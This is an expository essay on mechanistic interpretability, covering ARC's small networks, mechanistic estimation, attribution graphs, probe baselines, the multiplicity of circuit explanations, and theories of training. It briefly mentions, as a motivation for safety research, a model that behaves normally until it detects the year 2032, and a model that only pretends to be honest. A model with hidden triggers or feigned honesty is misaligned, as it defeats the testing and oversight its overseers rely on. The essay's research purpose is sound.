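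The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking it region by region would take too many bits, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps in the calculation. ARC found approximate symmetries that let one check replace several, and believes it more or less understands this network.

The third network has 432 weights and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC doesn't understand it, despite a good deal of effort. It did find that one neuron keeps track of the largest of the numbers before the most recent one. A few others compute the largest number with one of the inputs left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest gives the second-largest. With the inputs 3, 9 and 7, leaving out the 9 gives 7, while leaving out the 3 or the 7 still gives 9. ARC could explain five neurons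 in this way. Most of the other eleven have too many strong connections to one another for the same approach to work.

Readers of ARC's post have since got a little further. One comment, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, describes four neurons with a formula that depends on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula fits the neurons' activity very well (R² = 0.992), but the commenter hadn't looked at ten of the other neurons. Another reader in the same thread found that the network's internal state moves along a spiral as it reads the sequence. Jacob Hilton of ARC, apparently writing about these networks, later called the progress fairly marginal and said he recalled no other specific work on them in the previous six months.

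The network has only four hundred weights, and any current language model can do its task, finding the second-largest of ten numbers. The failure shows that people may not be able to find an account of a network even when it is small and its task is simple. It doesn't prove that this network has no short description, since someone may still find one.

### Explanation against random sampling

ARC also uses a more practical test. An explanation should lead to what it calls a mechanistic estimate, which is an estimate of the network's accuracy worked out from the weights and not from trying examples. The rival method is to run the network on random inputs and count how often it is right. If the true accuracy is p and one tries N inputs, the typical error of the count is

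√(p(1 − p) / N)

Running the network with 432 weights on 1,000 random inputs would give its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. To pass the test, a mechanistic estimate must be at least as close using the same amount of computing. The comparison is averaged over many versions of the network so that an estimate can't pass by luck.

Sampling requires no understanding of the network, so a useful explanation should do at least as well. For the network with ten weights, the explanation needs only a handful of operations to reach an accuracy that would take tens of thousands of samples. For the network with 32 weights, the two methods are about equal. ARC says that matching sampling on the network with 432 weights would be a major research breakthrough.

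One reason to want something better than sampling is that a network might behave well a billion times and then do something terrible, which testing a million inputs would not reveal. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk by Hilton, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Hilton's team tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small language models with one to four layers. Methods that used the models' internals did better than plain sampling, but clever sampling methods that ignored the internals did better still.

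ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports more success with mathematical problems that ARC generates at random. In 2026 ARC launched a contest to estimate the average output of networks with random weights. According to Hilton, the best entries in the warm-up round mostly extended ARC's method. The main round used deeper networks, with 32 hidden layers instead of 8. The blogger jamesrahenry, who seems to have taken part, says sampling was still the method to beat there. Random networks are easier to explain in one respect, because training hasn't put anything into them that needs explaining.

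The test is limited as a standard of understanding because it doesn't involve a person. A computer program could work through the weights and beat sampling, yet leave everyone as puzzled as before. ARC accepts this and describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability. An estimate of accuracy is also the answer to only one question. De Regt and Grimm would want to know whether someone can foresee what the network will do when the inputs or weights change, and a figure of 95.3% doesn't help with that.

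### Building the network by hand

Lillicrap and Kording's test is whether a person can write a network directly instead of training it. ARC's researchers have done this for the task of finding the second-largest number. Using the idea of leaving out one input at a time, they set a network's weights by hand, and it gets 99% of the sequences right, compared with 95.3% for the trained network with 432 weights. By this test, the researchers would seem to understand the system very well.

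But they say they don't, and their reasons are convincing. Their own network has 22 neurons, the trained one has 16, and they can't match most of the trained neurons to counterparts in the one they built. A watchmaker knows how to measure time but may not know how an unfamiliar watch works. Similarly, the hand-built network shows that ARC understands the task, which is the target domain, and has learned something from the trained network about how to do it. It doesn't explain how the trained network gets its answers, or why it gets nearly one in twenty wrong.

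The test worked better for the network with ten weights. ARC replaced its trained weights with 1 and −1, keeping the signs, and got a network that is never wrong. The hand-built version has the same parts in the same places, so we can learn something about the original from it.

This suggests a stricter form of the test, in which people replace parts of the trained network with parts they wrote by hand. If the network still behaves the same way, including making the same mistakes, they have described that network rather than another one that does the same job. Nanda and colleagues came close to this when they replaced 433 neurons with formulas. Nobody has done it for most of the neurons in ARC's 432-weight network.

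### Large language models

Language models have billions of weights, so researchers have mostly settled for explaining one behaviour at a time. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the best-known attempt, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in 2025. They used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. To make these graphs, they first trained a stand-in for part of the model, built from units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or rhyming words. Each graph shows which units contributed to the answer to one prompt, and through which other units.

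The model outputs "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, units for Dallas activate units for Texas, which combine with units for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas units with units for California, the model output "Sacramento" instead, which shows that it had computed the state as an intermediate step.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graph covers only part of what the model does, because the stand-in model doesn't reproduce the original perfectly and the method doesn't explain why the model attends to some tokens rather than others. Each graph also covers only one prompt. A person could understand why the model said "Austin" without being able to predict how it would answer a question about Chicago,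 and a collection of thousands of such graphs wouldn't be a short account of the model.

Another approach is to train networks that are easier to explain. Freeborn's point that training can favour simple solutions suggests that this might work. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a given task. The part that remained was about a sixteenth the size of the part left in ordinary models that predict text equally well. One task, for example, is to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects the opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies the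 kind of mark to the end of the text.

These are some of the clearest accounts yet of how a language model works. However, such models take far more compute to train than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained these models specifically to be explainable, and had only early results on using the method to explain existing ordinary models.

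### Full understanding or useful understanding

Researchers disagree about what to do next. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up on the near-complete reverse engineering of large models as their main aim. Nanda had led the successful reverse engineering of the addition network, but progress on large models had disappointed the team, and simple methods often did as well as elaborate ones on practical tasks. They now prefer to start from a concrete safety problem, try the simplest method first and measure whether it helps. The results on rare outputs support this approach, since the best methods didn't look inside the model.

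Leo Gao replied to this way of thinking in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it only pretends to be, people need to see the mechanism to tell which is right. Yip and colleagues give a related reason. Unusual behaviour could go undetected in any part of a network that an account leaves unexplained, so a partial account may be no use for worst-case guarantees. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director calls its search for mechanistic explanations an ambitious bet. That description is fair, because the plan hasn't yet worked on a network with 432 weights.

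ARC shares the ambitious goal but thinks that others who pursue it have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. If people are ever to understand a model with billions of weights completely, they will probably first need to be able to understand one with a few hundred weights easily.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. An engineer who wants to know whether a model is about to give dangerous advice may need only a reliable warning sign, even if most of the model remains unexplained. Someone who has to guarantee that a model will never give such advice needs an account with no large gaps, and nobody has one for an ordinary language model that is short enough for a person to read.

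## How can one tell the right account from others that fit as well?

An account of a system can be short, fit everything anyone has observed and still be wrong. Suppose the power in a flat goes off on winter evenings, always at about six. The tenant's rule, "it goes off at six", is very short and fits every case so far. The electrician's longer account is that the kettle and the heater draw about 13 amps each, the circuit breaker allows 16, and at six the tenant comes home, switches on the heater and makes tea. Both accounts fit the past power cuts equally well, so anyone who chooses by length has to choose the tenant's.

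### What makes an explanation robust

An explanation is robust if it stays correct for new inputs, interventions and methods of checking. The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a relation explains something only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions. An intervention changes one thing without directly changing anything else that might affect the result. If the tenant runs the kettle and the heater together at noon, the power goes off. If she leaves the heater off at six, the power stays on. So the power depends on the load and not on the hour. The electrician's rule would fail if somebody fitted a bigger breaker, but it still holds under many changes that make the tenant's rule fail.

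William Wimsatt, another philosopher, argued in 1981 for trusting what several independent methods agree on. The electrician can add up the figures on the appliances' labels, clamp a meter round the cable, or unplug the appliances one at a time. Each method can fail for a different reason. If each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly pointing to an overload, and the errors are independent, all three will do so only once in a thousand cases. The agreement means much less if the methods share a source of error.

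The physicist David Deutsch says in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details spoils it. If the tenant blames a ghost that hates evenings, she could replace the ghost with a curse, or say that it hates the smell of tea, and explain the power cuts just as well. The electrician's explanation would no longer work if he changed the breaker's limit to 30 amps or left out the heater, because the breaker wouldn't trip. A theory that is hard to vary may still be false, but evidence can count against it.

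Explanations of trained networks have run into trouble on all these counts.

### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied what single neurons in BERT, a Google language model, respond to. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In those from novels, somebody took an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have found a convincing interpretation and had no reason to doubt it.

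Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for the 25 neurons they examined but in only 14% of the random sets, so the researchers had not just imagined the patterns. But the annotators also saw one in 82% of the sets for "random directions", which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 neurons in the layer. Nobody would expect such a sum to stand for a concept. When the researchers compared the four collections, they counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

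Bolukbasi and colleagues think the illusion has several causes. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so when one sentence ranks at the top of the list, similar ones tend to rank near it. Each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, so these similar sentences differ from one collection to the next. Some annotators also found patterns much more readily than others.

In about one in fifty neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose. This would almost never happen by chance, so BERT seems to have some directions with a stable meaning. But people can't recognise these directions from ten top sentences in one collection.

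They advise testing an interpretation on several collections. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), which studies neurons that predict one particular next word, partly follows this advice by drawing the examples for each neuron from at least two collections. It acknowledges that a neuron might still respond most strongly only in one kind of text. Two collections may also be too few, since somebody who had tried neuron 221 on the Quora questions and the Wikipedia passages would still not have expected the briefcases.

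### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals seemed to track the emotions in the photographs. The analysis hadn't corrected for the large number of places a scan covers. If each place has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 1,000 of them will produce about 50 false alarms.

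*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports similar results from networks with random weights, which can't have learned anything. The researchers ran sentences from film reviews through an untrained copy of BERT. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's activations, to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It did better than guessing. "Awful" and "superb" are different inputs, and random layers may scramble the difference without destroying it, so the probe can learn to detect it.

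A fairer test compares the trained network with untrained copies of it, and not with guessing. The chance of getting such a good result without any training is roughly

p = (1 + number of untrained copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of untrained copies)

If 30 of 100 untrained copies do at least as well as the trained network, p is 31/101, or about 0.31. Researchers usually want p below 0.05 before they take a result seriously.

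The researchers applied this test to BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 untrained copies of the model. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the untrained copies. The later layers did tend to do better. When the probe had to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers passed the test.

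The trained network did better in a third test. The researchers used a small language model called Pythia and had a probe predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The probe explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed the names. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than random ones at first and clearly better by the end. So training the layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

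Other researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks with several other methods, including heat maps that highlight parts of a picture and searches for circuits. Agreement between methods is therefore weaker evidence that an explanation is right, since methods that would each find something in an untrained network may agree about a trained one and still be wrong.

### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

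In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose a task simple enough that they could examine the candidate explanations one by one. The task, XOR, is to answer "true" if exactly one of two inputs is true. Their network had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the whole job with the rest removed, and found 85 that never made a mistake. Then they looked for every way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fitted the neurons' activity. Each circuit allowed 536 readings on average, for a total of 45,543 accounts of one tiny network.

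They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two logical recipes for XOR and looking for places in the network that might hold the intermediate steps. They tested each place by intervention. Both recipes passed perfectly, with 159 possible placements between them. In another network of this size, the recipes that passed included "at least one is true, and not both" and "it is not the case that both or neither are true". These always give the same answer, but only the second computes "both or neither" as an intermediate step.

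The number 45,543 overstates the disagreement. For one circuit, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, and some differ only in what the last neuron would do if both neurons that feed it were off. No input ever turns both off. Someone could force them off and see what the last neuron does, so the question can be answered, though nobody has tested it yet.

Even so, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number but didn't solve the problem. A larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but think somebody would have to show why.

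Choosing the shortest account didn't single one out in their experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler case in which the shortest accounts are wrong. A system copies its input to two places, A and B, and outputs "true" if either of them is true. "The output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" both give the right answer for every input. They are equally short and, in Deutsch's terms, easy to vary, since one can swap A for B and the account still fits. But suppose someone sets A to "false" while the input is true. The output is still "true" because of B, so the first account is wrong. Setting B to "false" instead rules out the second account in the same way. Only the longer account, which mentions both places, predicts both results.

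### When does an algorithm describe a network?

To learn from an intervention, one has to know what it should do if the explanation is right. Causal abstraction is a theory about this, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the research that explains networks by the computations of their parts. Roughly, a simple algorithm describes a network if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

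Suppose a network adds three numbers, and somebody thinks that it starts by adding the first two. She runs it on 1, 2 and 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6. Next she repeats the first run, but swaps in the second run's activity at the place where she thinks the subtotal is. If she is right, the subtotal is now 9 instead of 3, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Lindsey and colleagues made a similar swap when they replaced Texas with California and got "Sacramento". To score an explanation, researchers try many such swaps:

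interchange accuracy = swaps after which network and algorithm agree / all swaps

The hard part is matching activity in the network to steps in the algorithm. A subtotal, for example, might be the activation of one neuron, a weighted sum of many, or some complicated function of them all. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if this function can be arbitrarily complicated. Such a match is not evidence that the network runs the algorithm, because the function itself can supply the algorithm.

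Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear functions (weighted sums). But this assumes that networks store information linearly. If they don't, researchers may miss the right account. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better match. One could count the bits needed to state the function as part of the explanation's length, in the spirit of minimum description length (MDL). That would rule out the thick codebook, but it wouldn't help to choose among functions of similar length. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests using linguistic theory to decide which functions are acceptable. This may work for grammar, but there seems to be no equally developed theory for most other things that language models do.

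### Rearranging five cards

A dispute about networks that combine rearrangements shows how difficult it can be to choose between accounts. There are 120 ways to rearrange five cards in a row. The network is given two of these rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group. The clock sums that Nanda and colleagues studied form another group.

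In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai and colleagues gave the first account, which extends the idea of adding angles on a circle. One can write each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does this multiplication and compares the result with every possible answer. In the simplest version, an answer scores one point for each card it puts in the right place. The correct answer gets 5 points and any other gets at most 3, because two rearrangements can't differ in the position of only one card.

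Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied similar networks in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and came to a different conclusion. They think the network sorts rearrangements into classes called cosets. One such class contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first card to third place. To check whether the combined rearrangement is in this class, the network only has to compare the place where the first rearrangement puts the first card with the place from which the second moves a card to third. If the two places match, the combined rearrangement is in the class. With enough such checks, the network can determine the whole combined rearrangement without multiplying any matrices.

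In the simple version, counting how many such checks support an answer gives exactly the same score as comparing matrices. Evidence that fits one of these accounts will therefore often fit the other, and we can't tell them apart from the outputs.

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues tried to use proof to decide between two earlier accounts. They found structure in the networks that both accounts had missed, and combined elements of each into a fuller account. They then turned it into a compact proof like the one Gross and colleagues had used for networks that pick the largest number. For a little under half of the networks, the proof guaranteed high accuracy with less work than checking every input. The earlier accounts alone gave no useful guarantee.

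This is good evidence that the earlier accounts were incomplete. But a rival account might support an equally good proof of accuracy, and the weak guarantees for the other networks don't establish how those networks work.

### Proposed rules for choosing

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network that performs well on new data already contains the explanation of its behaviour that researchers are looking for. This explanation is the steps the network takes from input to output, described in terms of the structure it has learned. An account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. By this standard, the clock method is a poor account of a network that uses the pizza method.

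But the definition doesn't settle which account is right. To compare an account's steps with activations, one again has to say which activity matches which step, so Sutter and colleagues' objection applies here too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say in a footnote that they argue the explanation inside a network is unique, but the cross-reference to that argument is broken in the published paper.

They also accept that the best account depends partly on who wants it. Someone who must guarantee that a network is safe needs more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. Every method also relies on assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a network's activity into meaningful features, assume that few features are active at once and that their effects add up.

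Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand all or most of what matters in the behaviour of such systems. They call this Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument for it, though they think mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the conjecture is false.

*Evaluating Explanations*, by the same two researchers, discusses explanatory virtues, the qualities such as simplicity that make one explanation better than another. We can use these virtues to shorten a list of candidate explanations, but not to choose between "the output comes from A" and "the output comes from B", because these accounts differ only in which source they name and so have the same virtues.

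*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would have to say which questions it should answer, which kinds of explanation they allow, and how they measure error. The total error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = average over all questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. If one permitted explanation has a lower error than all the others, the questions are enough to identify it. If several share the lowest error, researchers should report all of them instead of the one they happened to find. Adding questions can never increase the number of perfect explanations and may reduce it, as asking about interventions on A and B does.

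This would be a clear improvement, and parts of it take little effort, since 20 untrained copies are enough to get p below 0.05. But doing better than the untrained copies shows only that training made a difference, not that the explanation is correct. The method also doesn't determine which questions to ask, so a researcher could still pick those that favour her own explanation, although readers could see that she had.

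In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose explicit rules for what researchers may conclude from each kind of result. If a probe can read a property off the activations, they contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. To find out, researchers have to remove or change the information and see whether the network's behaviour changes. If it does, the part that carries the information matters, but researchers still don't know what that part does.

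Hu and colleagues illustrate the last point with zebra finches. When researchers briefly silence one brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. Silencing the region disrupts others that depend on it, so the breakdown doesn't show that the region itself produces the song. Experiments on language models can mislead in the opposite way. When researchers remove an attention head, later parts of the model may partly compensate, so the head can look less important than it was.

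Researchers should therefore first predict what follows from a part's supposed job, including what should stay the same when they interfere with that part. They can then check how the parts depend on one another, and which features of the account still hold in a network trained from a different random start. Sometimes the algorithm stays much the same while different parts carry it out. In that case, Hu and colleagues suggest, a description of the algorithm may be more stable than a list of neurons.

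Anyone following these rules could not have concluded much from a probe on film reviews. The rules are less useful for deciding when to stop testing. Two accounts may both predict the results of every experiment so far, and Hu and colleagues give no rule for how many more experiments a claim needs.

### Must there be one right account?

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that several accounts fit. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. Pragmatists would say that an explanation of a network is good enough if it helps people predict and control it.

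Researchers have had this argument about a method of searching for causal abstractions. Critics warned that its interventions might activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents how the network usually works. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanation still let people predict and manipulate the network. Both points can be true, because the critics wanted to know how the network usually works and the defenders wanted to control it.

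Realists think that a network carries out one particular algorithm and that an explanation should identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists, but points out that realists need the same evidence. Nobody can claim to have found the true algorithm while a rival account passes all the same tests.

Some accounts don't compete. "It adds angles" and a list of the neurons that do the adding can both be right, because they describe the same network at different levels of detail. Two accounts that predict the same result for every possible intervention don't compete in practice either, because no experiment could distinguish them. But "the output comes from A" and "the output comes from B" predict different results if A is removed. An engineer who wrongly believes the first may remove A to stop a dangerous behaviour and find that it continues. Before relying on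 an account, she should look for an intervention for which rival accounts predict a different result, and carry it out.

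## Is it enough to understand how a network was trained?

An engineer who can't decide between rival accounts of a trained network may still know exactly how it came about, since she may have written the training recipe herself. Lillicrap and Kording think that, at least for now, this is the understanding worth pursuing. Their argument has five steps:

1. People have a meaningful understanding of a system only if they have a compact description of it.
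2. A system that does many difficult things has to store a great many facts about the world, and most of these facts don't follow from any others.
3. A description without those facts can't do what the system does, so the trained network has no compact description that works.
4. The training recipe does have a compact description, which fits on a few pages.
5. Researchers should therefore concentrate on the recipe.

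Lillicrap and Kording illustrate the second step with balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody could work out these facts from a general principle. People recognise about 30,000 kinds of object, by one estimate Lillicrap and Kording cite, and know many such facts about each.

For the third step, they compare Go with noughts and crosses and its three rules. They estimate that Go has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games. Nobody knows a short set of rules for playing it well, though writers of Go books have long tried to find one. A few rules help, but learning the ones left out would still improve a player's game a great deal.

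Lillicrap and Kording also reported in 2019 that nobody could readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers. At 500 to a page, these would fill 200 pages, and people can't make sense of the compressed networks either. It is unclear how far newer methods could lower the figure.

### Does the argument hold?

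A short description isn't enough for understanding, and a long one may be understandable if people can take it in part by part. In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, a short reply in numbered aphorisms, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) imagine a network with 1,000 weights and a program with 10,000 lines of code. Programmers would understand the program better, despite its length, because they can say what a mistake in one part would do to the rest. The 432 weights of ARC's network would fit on one page, but ARC doesn't understand that network. Lillicrap and Kording could accept that a short description isn't enough, since they say only that compactness has been necessary so far.

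The second step is more convincing, but the third doesn't quite follow from it. A paper dictionary contains tens of thousands of facts that nobody could derive from one another, yet a child can learn how it works in ten minutes. Its description has two parts:

L(dictionary) = L(how it works) + L(entries)

The second part is long, but a person who understands the first can look up an entry when she needs it. A trained network might likewise have a compact mechanism and a large store of facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" by combining a fact about Dallas with one about Texas. If it does the same for other cities, a person could understand how it combines the facts without a list of them all.

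Some networks don't separate mechanism from facts so neatly. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network keeps track of the board, but apparently through many narrow rules of thumb. One applies only if somebody has just played on a particular square and two particular squares next to it are occupied. The rules of Othello fit on a page, so some of the length of this network's description comes from how the network learned rather than from the complexity of the game.

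The number of possible games also doesn't show that Go has no short strategy. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three matches from a pile of 1,000, and whoever takes the last match wins. This game can be played in more than 10²⁶⁰ ways, but the second player can always win by leaving a multiple of four after each turn. The failure of the Go books is better evidence, though it shows only that nobody has found a short strategy that people can use.

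Go is also an awkward example because AlphaZero learned it by playing against itself. Its weights therefore follow from the rules of the game, the training code and the random numbers that the code used. Together these are a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, since a computer could in principle use them to reproduce the weights. But it would have to repeat the whole training run, and it would end up with the same weights that nobody could read. Lillicrap and Kording therefore need to say that the network has no description that is both short and quick to use.

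Even that would be hard to prove. The compression methods of the time stopped at 100,000, and a better method might go further. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that a given set of axioms can't prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for a proof that some networks are impossible to understand, though Lillicrap and Kording also concede that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet. Such a proof would probably have to concern one kind of description, such as decision trees that fit on a page.

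Finally, an explanation can be useful even if it can't replace the network. For example, "light background, therefore wolf" is useful to the park ranger. Lillicrap and Kording are right that a heavily compressed Go program tends to play badly, but they accept that a simplified description can help with some practical predictions. How much it can leave out depends on what someone wants to know.

### What the recipe can and cannot explain

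The fourth step holds up well. A person who has only the weights of an image classifier can use them to label photographs but for little else. If she knows the recipe, she can train another classifier on X-rays, try a different architecture, or change the measure of error so that missing a tumour counts for more than a false alarm. Lillicrap and Kording stress this advantage, and it is why courses on neural networks mostly teach recipes.

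Knowing how a network was trained is much less useful for explaining a single answer. Suppose a bank's network rejects a customer's loan application, and she asks why. An engineer could tell her that the bank trained the network on past loans to predict who would repay. That is true, but it applies equally to every customer the network accepted, so it doesn't explain why the network rejected her.

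The training data are part of the recipe, and sometimes they do explain an answer. The snow in the wolf classifier's training photographs explains its mistakes, but there were only 20 photographs to look through. Lillicrap and Kording admit that this doesn't work for large collections. Someone who heard a description of every picture and label still wouldn't understand the collection as a whole.

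Engineers also can't always predict what a change to the recipe will do. Ierusalem and Senin object that when somebody makes a mistake in a network's architecture, people often can't say why it is a mistake or what else it affects. Their test is whether you can correct someone who claims that the best network for a task has 100 layers when it actually has 101. Few engineers in any field could be so exact, but the test checks for the right kind of knowledge, because someone who understood the recipe thoroughly could tell whether a change helps without training the network.

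### Laws of training

Simon and colleagues think a theory that provides this kind of knowledge is emerging, and they call it "learning mechanics". They look for laws about a few overall quantities and ignore most individual weights, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

One of these laws concerns η, the size of a training step. Imagine the error as the height of a valley, with training as a walk towards the bottom. The sharpness s measures how strongly the valley curves in its most curved direction. In the simplest valley, a weight at distance θ from the bottom has the error ½sθ², and the slope there is sθ. A training step then gives

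θ(new) = θ − η · sθ = (1 − ηs) · θ

If η is 0.1 and s is 15, each step multiplies the distance by −0.5, so a weight that starts at 8 moves to −4, 2 and −1 and settles. If s is 25 instead, each step multiplies the distance by −1.5, and the weight moves to −12, 18 and −27, further away each time. The dividing line is a sharpness of 2/η, which is 20 here.

Training can continue after the sharpness passes 2/η. When researchers trained three architectures on a standard set of small photographs, using all the photographs at every step, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. So someone who halves η from 0.1 to 0.05 can predict that the sharpness will level off near 40 instead of 20.

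Theorists can explain why the sharpness stops rising. Because real valleys are less regular than the one in the formula, the weights are pushed towards flatter ground when they start to swing from side to side. But nobody can yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness rises in realistic networks. The theory is also less complete for training that uses a few examples at a time, as most training does.

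Another result comes closer to passing Ierusalem and Senin's test. Normally, the best step size changes when engineers make a network wider by adding neurons to each layer. Theorists have worked out how to adjust the starting weights and step sizes for width so that the best setting stays nearly the same. Engineers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

Other laws are only measurements so far. Within one family of architectures, the error on new data falls in a regular way as the network grows, roughly as

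error = c · N^(−α)

where N is the number of weights. If α were 0.1, a network ten times as large would make about 21% less error. Researchers can measure α on small networks and extrapolate, but no theory can reliably predict its value for realistic networks and data.

None of these laws is about cats or dogs. Two classifiers could have the same sharpness even if one relied on the animal's ears and the other on the snow. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare their theory to physics and compare mechanistic interpretability to biology. They suggest that research on a model's abilities, personality and goals is more like psychology.

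They expect the two fields to help each other. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, or that only a few concepts are active at once. A theory of training might show when such assumptions hold. It might also explain why a mechanism forms, much as evolution explains why animals have the organs they do. Interpretability research can give theorists findings to explain, such as the circles in the addition networks.

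The comparison with evolution also shows why one field can't replace the other. William Harvey examined hearts and worked out in 1628 how they drive blood round the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. He might have learned from natural selection why animals have hearts, but he would still have had to look inside one to learn how it worked. Simon and colleagues treat the study of training as a complement to the study of trained networks, which makes their position more defensible than Lillicrap and Kording's fifth step.

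### Two networks that draw the same skull

If a training recipe led to much the same internal structure every time, people might learn a good deal about a network without looking inside it. Kumar and colleagues show that two networks can be very different inside even if their outputs are the same.

Each of their networks produces a single picture. It takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's colour, so the picture shows its output for every position on the grid. The activation of any neuron can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

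One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The software then made random changes to the networks that generated those pictures, sometimes adding neurons or connections, and showed the results. Nobody had a particular target in mind, and over many generations one line of pictures led to a skull.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same architecture from random weights for 100,000 steps to reproduce the skull, and the two networks' pictures look the same.

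In the evolved network, the neurons' pictures are left-right symmetric from an early layer on. Some neurons correspond to the overall shape of the skull and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are an irregular patchwork, and symmetry seems to appear only in the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues gradually changed one weight in the evolved network, the mouth opened, and changing another made the skull wink. Changing single weights in the trained network smeared or twisted the picture.

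Kumar and colleagues call the tidy structure a unified factored representation, because the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features separate. They call the messy kind a fractured entangled representation. The trained network might look messy only because its meaningful features correspond to combinations of neurons, so they looked at such combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions. They still found the same difference, and networks built from more conventional neurons were messy too.

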